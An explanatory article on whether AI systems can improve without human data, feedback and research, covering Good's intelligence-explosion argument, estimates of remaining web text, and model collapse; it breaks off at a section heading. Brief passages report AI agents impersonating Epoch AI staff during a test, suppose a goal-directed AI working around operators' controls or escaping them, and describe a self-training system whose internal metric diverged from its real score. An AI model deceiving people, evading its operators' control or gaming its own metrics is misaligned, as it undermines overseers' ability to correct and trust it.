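# Could AI systems learn without human input, and could their progress run away?

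## What would it mean for an AI system to be independent of human input?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build these models from human writing and human judgements of the models' answers, using methods that human researchers devise. Developers now also train models on text that other models wrote, and AI systems write much of the code behind new models. This has revived an old worry that AI could one day improve without any help from people, and keep improving until somebody stopped it. Judging that worry requires knowing what people contribute now, which is easiest to see by following one model through its training.

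### How developers make a language model

Most leading AI companies do not publish their training recipes. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, publishes the recipes for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the data, code and running time of the whole training process.

Training begins with pretraining. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A training program shows the model a stretch of text and compares its guess at the next token (a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word) with the actual next token. The program then changes the weights slightly to make the actual token more likely. The model trained this way on 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly text that web crawlers had gathered, plus other material such as academic PDFs. It then trained on another 100 billion tokens, with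 a larger share of mathematics and code, and then on long documents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pretraining as often the stage that takes the most data and computation.

People write the training text, usually for some other purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers and data workers collect, clean and standardise this raw material before training starts.

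A pretrained model can continue a document but will not reliably answer a question, so developers train it further with human feedback. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a paper on detecting which texts were used to train a model, defines the methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on pairs of a prompt and a good response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The Olmo 3 team used direct preference optimization, a simpler method that skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of a better and a worse answer.

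*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) repeated most of this recipe, using 2.1 million example responses and then 150,000 pairs. About 302,000 of the examples come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, and 7,132 come from OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. But some of the Olmo 3 material is synthetic, meaning that a model produced it. The term "human feedback" already slightly overstates people's role in this stage, because often the person involved chose the model that wrote the examples and never read most of them.

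The last stage is reinforcement learning with a verifier, which is anything that checks answers without a person. For example, the model attempts a maths problem, a program compares the final number with a stored answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *OLMo-Detect* describes a recipe that uses problems from two existing sets of maths questions, plus prompts with instructions a program can check. Nobody marks the model's answers, but people wrote the problems and answer keys beforehand and chose what to test.

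All of this also requires research and hardware. The *Olmo 3* paper lists more than sixty authors. Training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which Ettinger and colleagues estimate cost $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip per hour. That estimate covers applying the finished method once and excludes the research needed to develop it.

Human input therefore comes in four kinds: data; judgement, which includes feedback, rewards and tests; research labour; and material support with permission, meaning chips, power, money and somebody's approval. A system can need less of one kind and still depend on the others. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning with a verifier directly to the pretrained model, without fine-tuning examples or preference pairs. This removed much of the human judgement, though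 not all, since they had deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning in the earlier training text. The variant still relied on the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. A headline about a model that "learned without human feedback" can be accurate even when the system depends on people for nearly everything.

### The runaway argument, taken apart

The worry that AI progress could run away is usually told as one story. Schlak (2026) outlines it in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, an article for the German magazine Der Spiegel: a model programs a more powerful copy of itself, that copy builds a still more powerful one, and so on. The fuller story contains four claims, and one can accept some of them and reject the rest.

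1. Developers are counting on time. On this view they know that present methods fall short and are waiting for models good enough to do the rest. For that to be true, developers would have to be planning around the wait, and the missing ingredient would have to be something that waiting delivers, such as cheaper chips or better models, and not an idea that somebody still has to have. Some investors are certainly making a bet of this sort. Schlak reports that Recursive Superintelligence, the start-up of the computer scientist Jeff Clune, raised more than $650 million within a few months. Clune himself puts the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within five.

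2. The machines will go on consuming data until someone stops them. As a description of pretraining this is wrong. Olmo 3's pretraining, with the two shorter stages that follow it, ended after about 47 days, at a token count its makers had chosen, and a finished model of this kind learns nothing more until someone trains it again. (Researchers do experiment with models whose weights change during use.) The claim makes more sense about companies. They would have to keep ordering larger runs, keep finding data for them, and keep getting enough improvement to justify the bill.

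3. At some point the machines will supply their own data and research. Models would have to produce training material that teaches them something they could not already do. Separately, AI systems would have to pick research questions, run the experiments and tell a good result from a bad one. Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, told Schlak that humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that the AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results. "The real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification," he said.

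4. From then on, progress feeds itself beyond control. Each round of improvement would have to make the next at least as productive, with no growth in what people put in. People would also have to be unable, or unwilling, to withdraw the chips, the electricity and the approval. These conditions are independent. Progress could speed up by itself inside a data centre whose owner can still switch it off, and an AI system could slip out of its owner's control without getting any cleverer.

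### Two loops that people confuse

The claim about data and research bundles together two processes, which deserve names of their own.

In the data loop, a model learns from material it made, and this training changes the model itself. In STaR, a method from 2022, the model writes out its reasoning on a set of questions, a program keeps the attempts that reached the correct answer, the model trains on those, and the cycle repeats. The loop replaces human data and, when a verifier does the filtering, some human judgement. Self-play goes further by having the system set its own tasks.

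In the research loop, AI systems replace the labour of engineers and scientists in producing a better method or a new model. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and tests programs, found faster ways of multiplying matrices and better ways of scheduling work in data centres, and Google used such results in its own AI infrastructure. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) write in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, that with AI research, improvement "compounds across systems, not within one".

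Either loop can run without the other. People invented STaR and decide when to use it, while AlphaEvolve's faster arithmetic would help train even a model that learns only from human prose. A model's ability to write excellent practice problems for itself is therefore very little evidence that it could plan a research programme, and an AI that writes most of a company's code does not make human text any less necessary. Both loops also depend on chips that neither produces.

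The usual label, recursive self-improvement, does not help much here. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some companies use it whenever AI contributes anything to improving models, and others only when AI does the whole job. In the same article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. By the loose definition, recursive self-improvement has been going on for a while. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) deliberately adopts the loose definition to include cases where humans do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. That choice is sensible, but it means that using the label does not imply a runaway.

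### The step that Good took for granted

The prediction comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can have it design a better one, and that at this point an "explosion" will "clearly occur". The famous version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

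Good uses "clearly" and "unquestionably" in place of evidence for a premise his argument needs, that the gains do not shrink from one machine to the next. Suppose the ultraintelligent machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale of ability, the successor manages an improvement of 5 points, the next machine 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but none is ever more than 20 points better than the first. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated a premise of this kind explicitly as the "proportionality thesis": an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

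Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, did more than anyone to bring the idea into the present debate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), credit him with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and plausibly with inventing it. According to a summary of his 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, his early position was that a process good at improving other processes, once turned on itself, should either flatline or go "FOOM" (improve explosively), and that progress on anything like a human scale was extremely unlikely. Compilers, which a comment under his post *Sustained Strong Recursion* brings up, show how flatlining can happen. A compiler translates code into machine instructions and speeds it up along the way. If it optimises itself, it runs faster but produces the same output as before, so a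 second pass gains nothing.

By 2013 the question had become one of quantity. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. What mattered there was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. Yudkowsky sketches three possible futures for AI on this pattern:

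- With k below 1 there is a "fizzle". Each further step in ability costs many times more work than the last, and even millions of brilliant machines achieve little more than one.
- With k slightly above 1 there is a "combustion". AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth quickens by degrees.
- With k well above 1 there is an explosion. His argument for this case is that evolution did not need exponentially more effort to get from earlier hominids to humans, and that an AI, unlike a human, could reinvest its gains in a bigger and faster mind.

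The time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle can matter as much as the size of its gain. In Fermi's reactor, most neutrons were released immediately (the "prompt" neutrons), but a small fraction arrived late, and the reactor needed the late ones to get its multiplication factor above 1. If it had reached the same factor of 1.0006 on prompt neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI research loop that has to wait months for a training run is slow in the same way. Yudkowsky also notes that his comparison fails in one respect, because uranium does not push a control rod back out, whereas an AI system with goals might well work around any obstacles its operators put in its way.

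He left the value of k open, and economists have since tried to estimate it. Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's sentence and reply that the explosion may not follow, either because ideas get harder to find or because human labour, computing power or data run short. In their basic model, AI progress keeps accelerating by itself only if a one per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency (how little computation a given ability requires) speeds up the discovery of further gains by more than one per cent, with everything else fixed. Whether it does is an empirical question that can't be settled by defining an ultraintelligent machine.

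### How far people are out of the loop

Meanwhile researchers have been building loops of many sorts. Chen and colleagues sort theirs along two axes, the first being what the system improves.

| What the system improves | Papers | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use | 393 | A model criticises and rewrites its own draft |
| Its weights, through training | 340 | STaR |
| Its evaluator, the signal that defines "better" | 318 | Models that grade single steps of reasoning |
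| The research process | 139 | AlphaEvolve |

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The other axis is how much people still oversee the system. At the first level, a person reviews each change. At the second, an automatic signal judges the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to release. At the third, the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements with no human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers are at the second level, and their systems work towards a fixed target that people chose. Chen and colleagues think the stakes are highest when a system has no human review and also rewrites its own definition of "better", a combination that is still very rare.

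The counts call for some caution because the corpus is a sample of public papers, one person classified them, and roughly one in seven of the papers from a supplementary search turned out to be peripheral to the subject. More importantly, a survey like this can include only the work that the leading companies publish, and those companies would have the most advanced loops.

According to the survey, A-Evolve-Training is the published system that comes closest to running without people. It ran the entire post-training (everything after pretraining) of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks, with no human in the loop. It proposed changes to the data and the recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. It placed eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. Partway through, its internal measure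 of progress kept reaching new highs while the external score stayed flat, and the system changed its search to stop relying on that measure. The system took over much of the research labour and judgement, but people had set the objective and the range of things it could try, and it started from a model that had already been pretrained.

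## How much human data is there, and is it running out?

Even A-Evolve-Training needed a pretrained model, so the supply of human text would still matter if AI systems took over everything else. The standard estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gives an 80 per cent chance that developers will reach full use of that stock between 2026 and 2032.

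"Full use" here means a single training run with a dataset as large as the whole stock. Training doesn't destroy text, so many companies can train on the same encyclopaedia article, but developers would have no additional text for the next, larger model.

### Counting the text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated from the size of Google's index that there are 250 billion web pages, though the true number could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so these central figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their paper simulates the uncertainty in each quantity, which gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

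They also estimated the total by adding up the text that internet users upload each year (180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024), and got 3,100 trillion tokens. They treat this as an upper bound because it includes material that search engines can't reach.

Much of the web is junk, so the raw count has to be reduced. Other researchers had trained models on web text filtered more or less strictly and compared the results. On that evidence, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers can use between 10 and 40 per cent of the text, after removing duplicates, without much harm to the model. They then multiplied the estimate by up to five, because a model can learn from the same page more than once. For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting it three times gives about 300 trillion.

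On these assumptions, the amount of distinct text of decent quality is closer to 100 trillion tokens than to the headline figure of 300 trillion. People who compare a new model's dataset with the headline figure often miss this, and so overestimate how much text is left.

### How much text a training run needs

Villalobos and colleagues estimated future demand for text by averaging two projections. The first extends the historical trend, in which the datasets of notable language models grew about 2.4-fold a year, with the largest in 2024 holding around 10 trillion tokens. The second is based on how much computing power developers will be able to afford and how much text they would need to train models with it.

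That calculation uses a rule from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained DeepMind's Chinchilla model in 2022. With a fixed amount of training compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. They found that the best balance for an ordinary model is about 20 tokens per weight, and training at that ratio is called compute-optimal. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the total compute is C = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. At the optimum, N = D/20, so C = 0.3 × D² and D = √(C/0.3).

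For example, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter*, a table of openly released models. Dividing that figure by 0.3 and taking the square root gives 11.3 trillion tokens, or about 4 per cent of the estimated stock, though Meta actually used 15.6 trillion.

The text that a compute-optimal training run needs grows only with the square root of its compute. Such a run would need 5 × 10²⁸ operations, some 1,300 times the compute of Llama 3.1, to train on all the usable text, which by then would have grown to around 400 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate was that developers would reach that level of compute in 2028.

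Meta used more text than the formula gives because the formula leaves out the cost of running the model after training. A company pays for training once, but it pays to run the model every time somebody uses it, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. So developers often "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more text and accepting a slightly worse result for the same training compute. Overtraining by a factor of 5 means using 100 tokens per weight instead of 20. For the same training compute, the model shrinks as the dataset grows, so this takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text as the formula gives. Overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times as much as the formula gives.

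Overtraining moves the date considerably. The data was projected to be fully used in 2027 if the largest models were overtrained by a factor of 5, and in 2025 if the factor was 100. At a factor of 100, a training run with only about seven times the compute of Llama 3.1 would use 300 trillion tokens. That factor was the upper end of what might be profitable for developers, according to a simplified model. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model came close to it, but at that size even extreme overtraining needs only 15 trillion tokens.

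### What has happened since the forecast

The forecast, from June 2024, revised the same group's 2022 prediction that high-quality text would be fully used by 2024. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could work better as training data than collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. They had also found that models could train on the same text several times without much loss, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. These findings moved the predicted date four years later, though the web itself had barely changed.

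Epoch AI does not seem to have revised its estimate of the stock lately. Its *Data Insights* entries from mid-September to mid-November 2026 list no new estimate, and neither does its *Our latest work*, which continues into early December. Others still repeat the old one. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* cites the range of 2026 to 2032 from Stanford University's AI Index, where it appears next to the phrase "peak data".

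Datasets have grown in the meantime. The last row of the table below comes from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the other rows come from Epoch AI's list. Some of these models are sparse, meaning they use only part of their weights for any one token, so the last column counts only active weights.

| Model | Released | Training tokens | Tokens per active weight |
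|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 trillion | 248 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 673 |

The scenario in which developers reached full use of the stock in 2025 clearly did not happen with these models. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, among the largest figures any developer has published, are 11 per cent of the estimated stock. DeepSeek's corpus held "more than 32T tokens", so it can hardly have repeated much text, and it used about a third of the roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text.

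Datasets have also grown more slowly than projected. At the projected rate of 2.4-fold a year, they would have gone from 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to more than 80 trillion by 2026. If they grew from DeepSeek's 33 trillion at that rate, they would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028. At the actual pace between Llama 3-70B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a little under 1.5-fold a year, they would reach it in about 2032. Both dates fall within the original window. This is a rough extrapolation from two models, and the companies with the strongest systems mostly don't disclose their dataset sizes.

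The right-hand column has changed much faster than the one beside it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active weights in openly released models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Part of this growth comes from overtraining and part from the shift to sparse models, to which the 20-to-1 rule doesn't apply without adjustment. Developers are choosing to use more text per unit of compute than they did when the rule appeared.

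### Getting more out of the same text

The easiest way to get more out of the existing data is to train on it more than once. According to a feature in Nature (Jones, 2024), Epoch changed its estimate because Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model learned about as much from four passes over a dataset as from one pass over four times as much fresh text. The benefit of further passes fell off quickly.

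Computing power is growing much faster than the web, so developers may soon have too little text for their compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked what developers should do in that case. They repeatedly trained models on the same 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, a model with 300 million weights improved at first, but with more passes it got worse at predicting new text because it had begun to memorise the training text. Making the model larger helped little, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

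Two changes fixed this. Kim and colleagues raised weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero and makes memorising harder, to about 30 times its usual strength for the largest models, and bigger models then got steadily better again. The researchers also trained several models independently and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Extrapolating to unlimited compute, they estimated that the ordinary recipe, which already includes repetition, would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two changes combined. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but they were able to train a single small model to imitate an ensemble of eight and keep 83 per cent of the benefit.

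DeepSeek trained on about 165,000 times as much data as that dataset contains, so the experiment was far smaller than a real training run, though Kim and colleagues predict that the saving persists at larger scales. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) also finds that ensembling lets extra compute keep improving the result, but it uses an even smaller set of 100 million distinct tokens.

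If the fivefold saving did hold for the largest models, it would delay the shortage by slightly less than two years, because datasets are growing 2.4-fold a year. Pablo Villalobos told Nature that if new sources of text provided ten times as much data, that would add only around three years. Even a large one-time improvement can't keep up for long with demand that multiplies every year, but repeated improvements might. Better training methods have been cutting the compute needed for a given performance by about 2.5-fold a year, and Villalobos and colleagues think some unknown part of that comes from making better use of data.

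Developers could also leave the dataset at 300 trillion tokens and build bigger models. Epoch calculates that this could achieve at most the equivalent of another hundredfold increase in compute, after which improvement would level off.

### Private data, pictures and paid experts

A lot of text never appears on the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around one quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. Adding both would delay the point when all available text is in use by about a year and a half. They doubt anyone will get that much, because training on private messages would be a grave violation of privacy, much of the writing is poor, and rival companies own it. Each company still has its own share, and Meta told Nature that it trains on audio and images from its virtual-reality headsets.

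Images and video add less training data than one might expect. If an image, or a second of video, is worth about 30 tokens, the web holds the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens in images and 1,350 trillion in video, before any discount for quality. Villalobos and colleagues conclude that this isn't enough to prevent a shortage, but their conclusion depends heavily on the conversion rate. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times more data through sight than a language model gets from its text, and he concludes instead that machines should learn from the senses.

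Training on images may also improve a model's language ability. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, says that training on text and images together from early on improves both abilities. This is a developer's account of its own method, and the result may not hold generally.

Paying people to write more prose could not realistically fill the gap. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Developers instead buy small amounts of specialised work, such as a lawyer's worked answer or a programmer's correction. An OpenAI spokesperson included "data from AI trainers" in a list of sources given to Nature. Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals for this work, owes its fast growth to the biggest AI companies,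 according to a headline in The Information based on company documents.

A newer product is the training environment, software in which a model attempts a task and receives a score. It might imitate an office computer with a spreadsheet to repair. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on an earlier model, describes reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on Epoch's forecast, now helps lead Mechanize, a company that builds training environments.

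Such purchases add very few tokens, so the estimate of 300 trillion is a poor measure of them. A person who builds an environment decides what counts as success, rather than supplying data as an essay writer does. A model can then make thousands of attempts that are judged by that one decision. For tasks that are hard to score automatically, the DeepSeek team has the model grade answers against written criteria, and reports good results with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". In both cases developers need less human material per unit of training, but they still need people to set the standard.

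### Blocked sites, licences and lawsuits

Meanwhile, some of the existing data is becoming harder to get. Website owners can block crawlers, the programs that collect pages, or use their terms of service to forbid the use of their text for AI. The Data Provenance Initiative, a grass-roots group led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, audits AI datasets. Nature reports that the group examined the best and most-used web sources in three common datasets. The share of tokens that site owners had placed off limits to crawlers rose from less than 3 per cent in 2023 to between 20 and 33 per cent in 2024.

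By the same calculation, losing a third of the whole stock would bring the shortage forward by about half a year. That understates the damage, because many of the best sites are among those that block crawlers, but blocking doesn't affect copies collected earlier. The restrictions probably affect newcomers and universities most, and Longpre expects academics to suffer most if they have to pay for access.

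Courts are deciding how much the law requires AI companies to pay for training text. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and eight other American newspapers followed in April 2024. The companies argue that learning from published text is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), a federal district judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Other courts need not follow the judge's reasoning. If they do, companies that can afford to buy books will still be able to train on them.

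Some developers also get training data through private licences. DeepSeek says in its V4 model card that it pretrains on public web data and data licensed from third parties. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* points out that the technical report names no specific datasets or licence sources, so outsiders can't tell how much licensed text there is or who was paid for it.

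The web is also filling up with text that no human wrote. The DeepSeek team filters out mass-produced and templated pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, a loss of variety that can occur when models train on model output. Counting web pages today would therefore overstate the supply of human writing, by an amount nobody has measured well.

### Do machines consume data until someone stops them?

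People set the length of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training run, as they did for Olmo 3. The training program reads the 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million, which takes about 350,000 steps. The learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the weights, rises at the start, stays level for most of the run, and drops to a tenth of its peak near the end. Someone has to know when the run will end to schedule this drop. The program stops on its own after the final batch.

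DeepSeek's engineers had to work even to reach the planned end of training. They reported sudden jumps in the model's error, which they handled by going back to an earlier saved state until they found ways to suppress the cause.

Economics also limits the length of training runs. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that leading developers' runs have grown about 1.4-fold a year in length since 2020. It also finds that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a company that waits can start with better chips and methods. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027.

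AI companies' demand for compute keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A company's board or investors could still refuse to pay for the next training run.

Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, partly change this. Moonshot built a large pipeline in which agents generate training data for Kimi K2, and DeepSeek added data from agents' work in the middle of V4's training. In reinforcement learning, every attempt at a task produces new material, so the supply doesn't run out. In 2024 OpenAI said that its models were producing 100 billion words a day, or more than 36 trillion a year, about as much text as the training sets of the time contained. The next section discusses whether a model can learn anything new from such output. Every attempt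 at a task uses compute, however, so the developer's budget still limits training.

Developers also have less control over which data goes in when an agent finds it on the internet than when engineers assemble it beforehand. In October 2026, during an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. They reached no private data, and this was a test rather than a training run. But a developer who lets agents collect training material from the live web has to limit what they can reach as well as how long they run.

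## Can a model learn from data it made itself?

A model can produce an endless supply of text to train on. The obvious objection is that this text shouldn't teach it anything, because everything a model writes comes from what it has already learned.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026) state this objection precisely in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, using a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let X be what the model should learn, such as which answers to maths problems are correct. Let D be the training data and Z the trained model. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures, in bits, how much someone could find out about X by inspecting Z. If the model learns about X only through the data, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D), whatever the training method. Now suppose a model Z₁ writes all the training data for its successor Z₂, and nothing else enters the process. Then I(X;Z₂)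 ≤ I(X;Z₁), so the successor has at most as much information about X as Z₁ had. Random sampling doesn't help, because random numbers carry no information about X.

### What the objection leaves out

The theorem is correct, but it applies only when nothing else enters, and in the methods that work something usually does.

Suppose a model in a STaR loop gets a certain kind of maths problem right one time in four. Of 4,000 answers, the checking program keeps about 1,000 for training. The right answers were already in the model's output, and the program added the information about which ones they were. If S stands for the program's verdicts, the limit on the next model's information about X rises to I(X;Z₁) + I(X;S|Z₁). The second term is the information about X that the verdicts add to what the first model contained. Each yes-or-no verdict can add at most one bit, and if the model never gets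 a problem right, the program keeps no answers for training.

The verdicts also have to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues trained a judge model to decide whether answers met a user's requirements. In one version, the judge had to guess the requirements and was trained each round on its own earlier verdicts. It accepted fewer answers every round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers hadn't changed.

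Computation can add something too. The data processing inequality treats a learner as if it instantly knew everything that followed from its data, ignoring the calculation required. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play in board games using only the rules and a training algorithm. In the classical theory, AlphaZero learned almost nothing because the rules already contained all the information, but it plainly learned more than that. Multiplication gives a simpler example. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. A program can therefore multiply primes, present the product as a question and the primes as its answer, and produce solved problems that it could never have solved itself.

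Finzi and colleagues define "epiplexity" as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, excluding whatever looks like noise to that learner. Computation can increase the epiplexity of data, but the added structure isn't guaranteed to be useful for any particular task. Their result therefore removes the theoretical barrier to a model learning from data it made itself, but doesn't show that the model will improve.

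Finally, the new text may draw on old text. A model that rewrites a document takes its facts from the document, and a small model trained on a larger one's output learns some of what the larger one learned from human writing. Even when the collection of documents is fixed, a trained model usually holds much less information than the collection contains. If the original text remains part of the process, further training can bring the model closer to that limit without contradicting any theorem.

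### How models collapse

When none of these things enters the loop, the loss can be severe. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on that dataset, had it write another, and so on.

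The researchers measured each generation's perplexity, or how badly it predicts, on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28. The damage was minor when they mixed a random 10 per cent of the original data into each generation's training.

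The samples look worse than these scores. The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with somewhat muddled sentences about architecture. The fifth generation's continuation was mostly a list of languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. However, OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before any fine-tuning, so the later models, with a score of 28, still retained most of what the first one had learned about the task.

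Collapse begins with the loss of rare cases. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case the next generation can't learn about it. Shumailov and colleagues call this stage early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Models also add their own mistakes, because they can't represent the data perfectly and training doesn't find the best possible weights. Later generations in the experiment produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some text that the first model would never have produced.

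The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably made the result worse. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so unusual phrasing disappeared faster than it would have with ordinary random sampling. To check whether repetitive text was to blame, they penalised repetition, and perplexity doubled.

### A bell curve that shrinks

The same thing happens to a simple bell curve, or normal distribution, where we can calculate the loss exactly. The first curve has a variance of 1. In each round, we draw 100 samples from the current curve and fit a new one to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the normal distribution that makes the samples most probable. The new curve's mean is the samples' average, and its variance is their average squared distance from that average.

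This variance comes out slightly too small. The average of 100 samples lies in the middle of those particular samples, so they are closer to it than to the true mean. The expected variance is 99/100 of the true variance. Each generation multiplies the expected variance by 0.99 again, so after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the original.

A typical run loses more variance than the average suggests, because a few runs with a large variance pull the average up. The median run has only about 13 per cent of its variance left. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the formula and keeps the average over many runs at 1, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance of an individual run still goes to zero with probability 1.

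Now keep all the earlier samples and fit each new curve to the whole pool. In generation k the newest batch makes up only 1/k of the pool. The batch has slightly too little spread around its own average, which lowers the pool's variance by a fraction 1/(100k). But the batch's average also differs a little from that of the older samples, which adds back (k−1)/(100k²). The net loss is 1/(100k²), so the expected variance after many generations is

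(1 − 1/100) × (1 − 1/400) × (1 − 1/900) × …

The losses shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total loss is about 1.6 per cent and the variance never falls below about 98 per cent.

Keeping the real samples in the pool matters, not just the pool's size. If a developer discards the old samples each time but draws more new ones (200 in the second generation, 300 in the third, and so on), the loss in generation k is 1/(100k). The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so the variance eventually reaches zero, though very slowly.

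| Generation | Replace with 100 new samples | Replace with a growing new set | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 92.8% | 98.4% |

The same series also applies to other kinds of error, and *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its title from the series. When each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, the variance of an estimate grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it doubles by the second.

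### Adding instead of replacing

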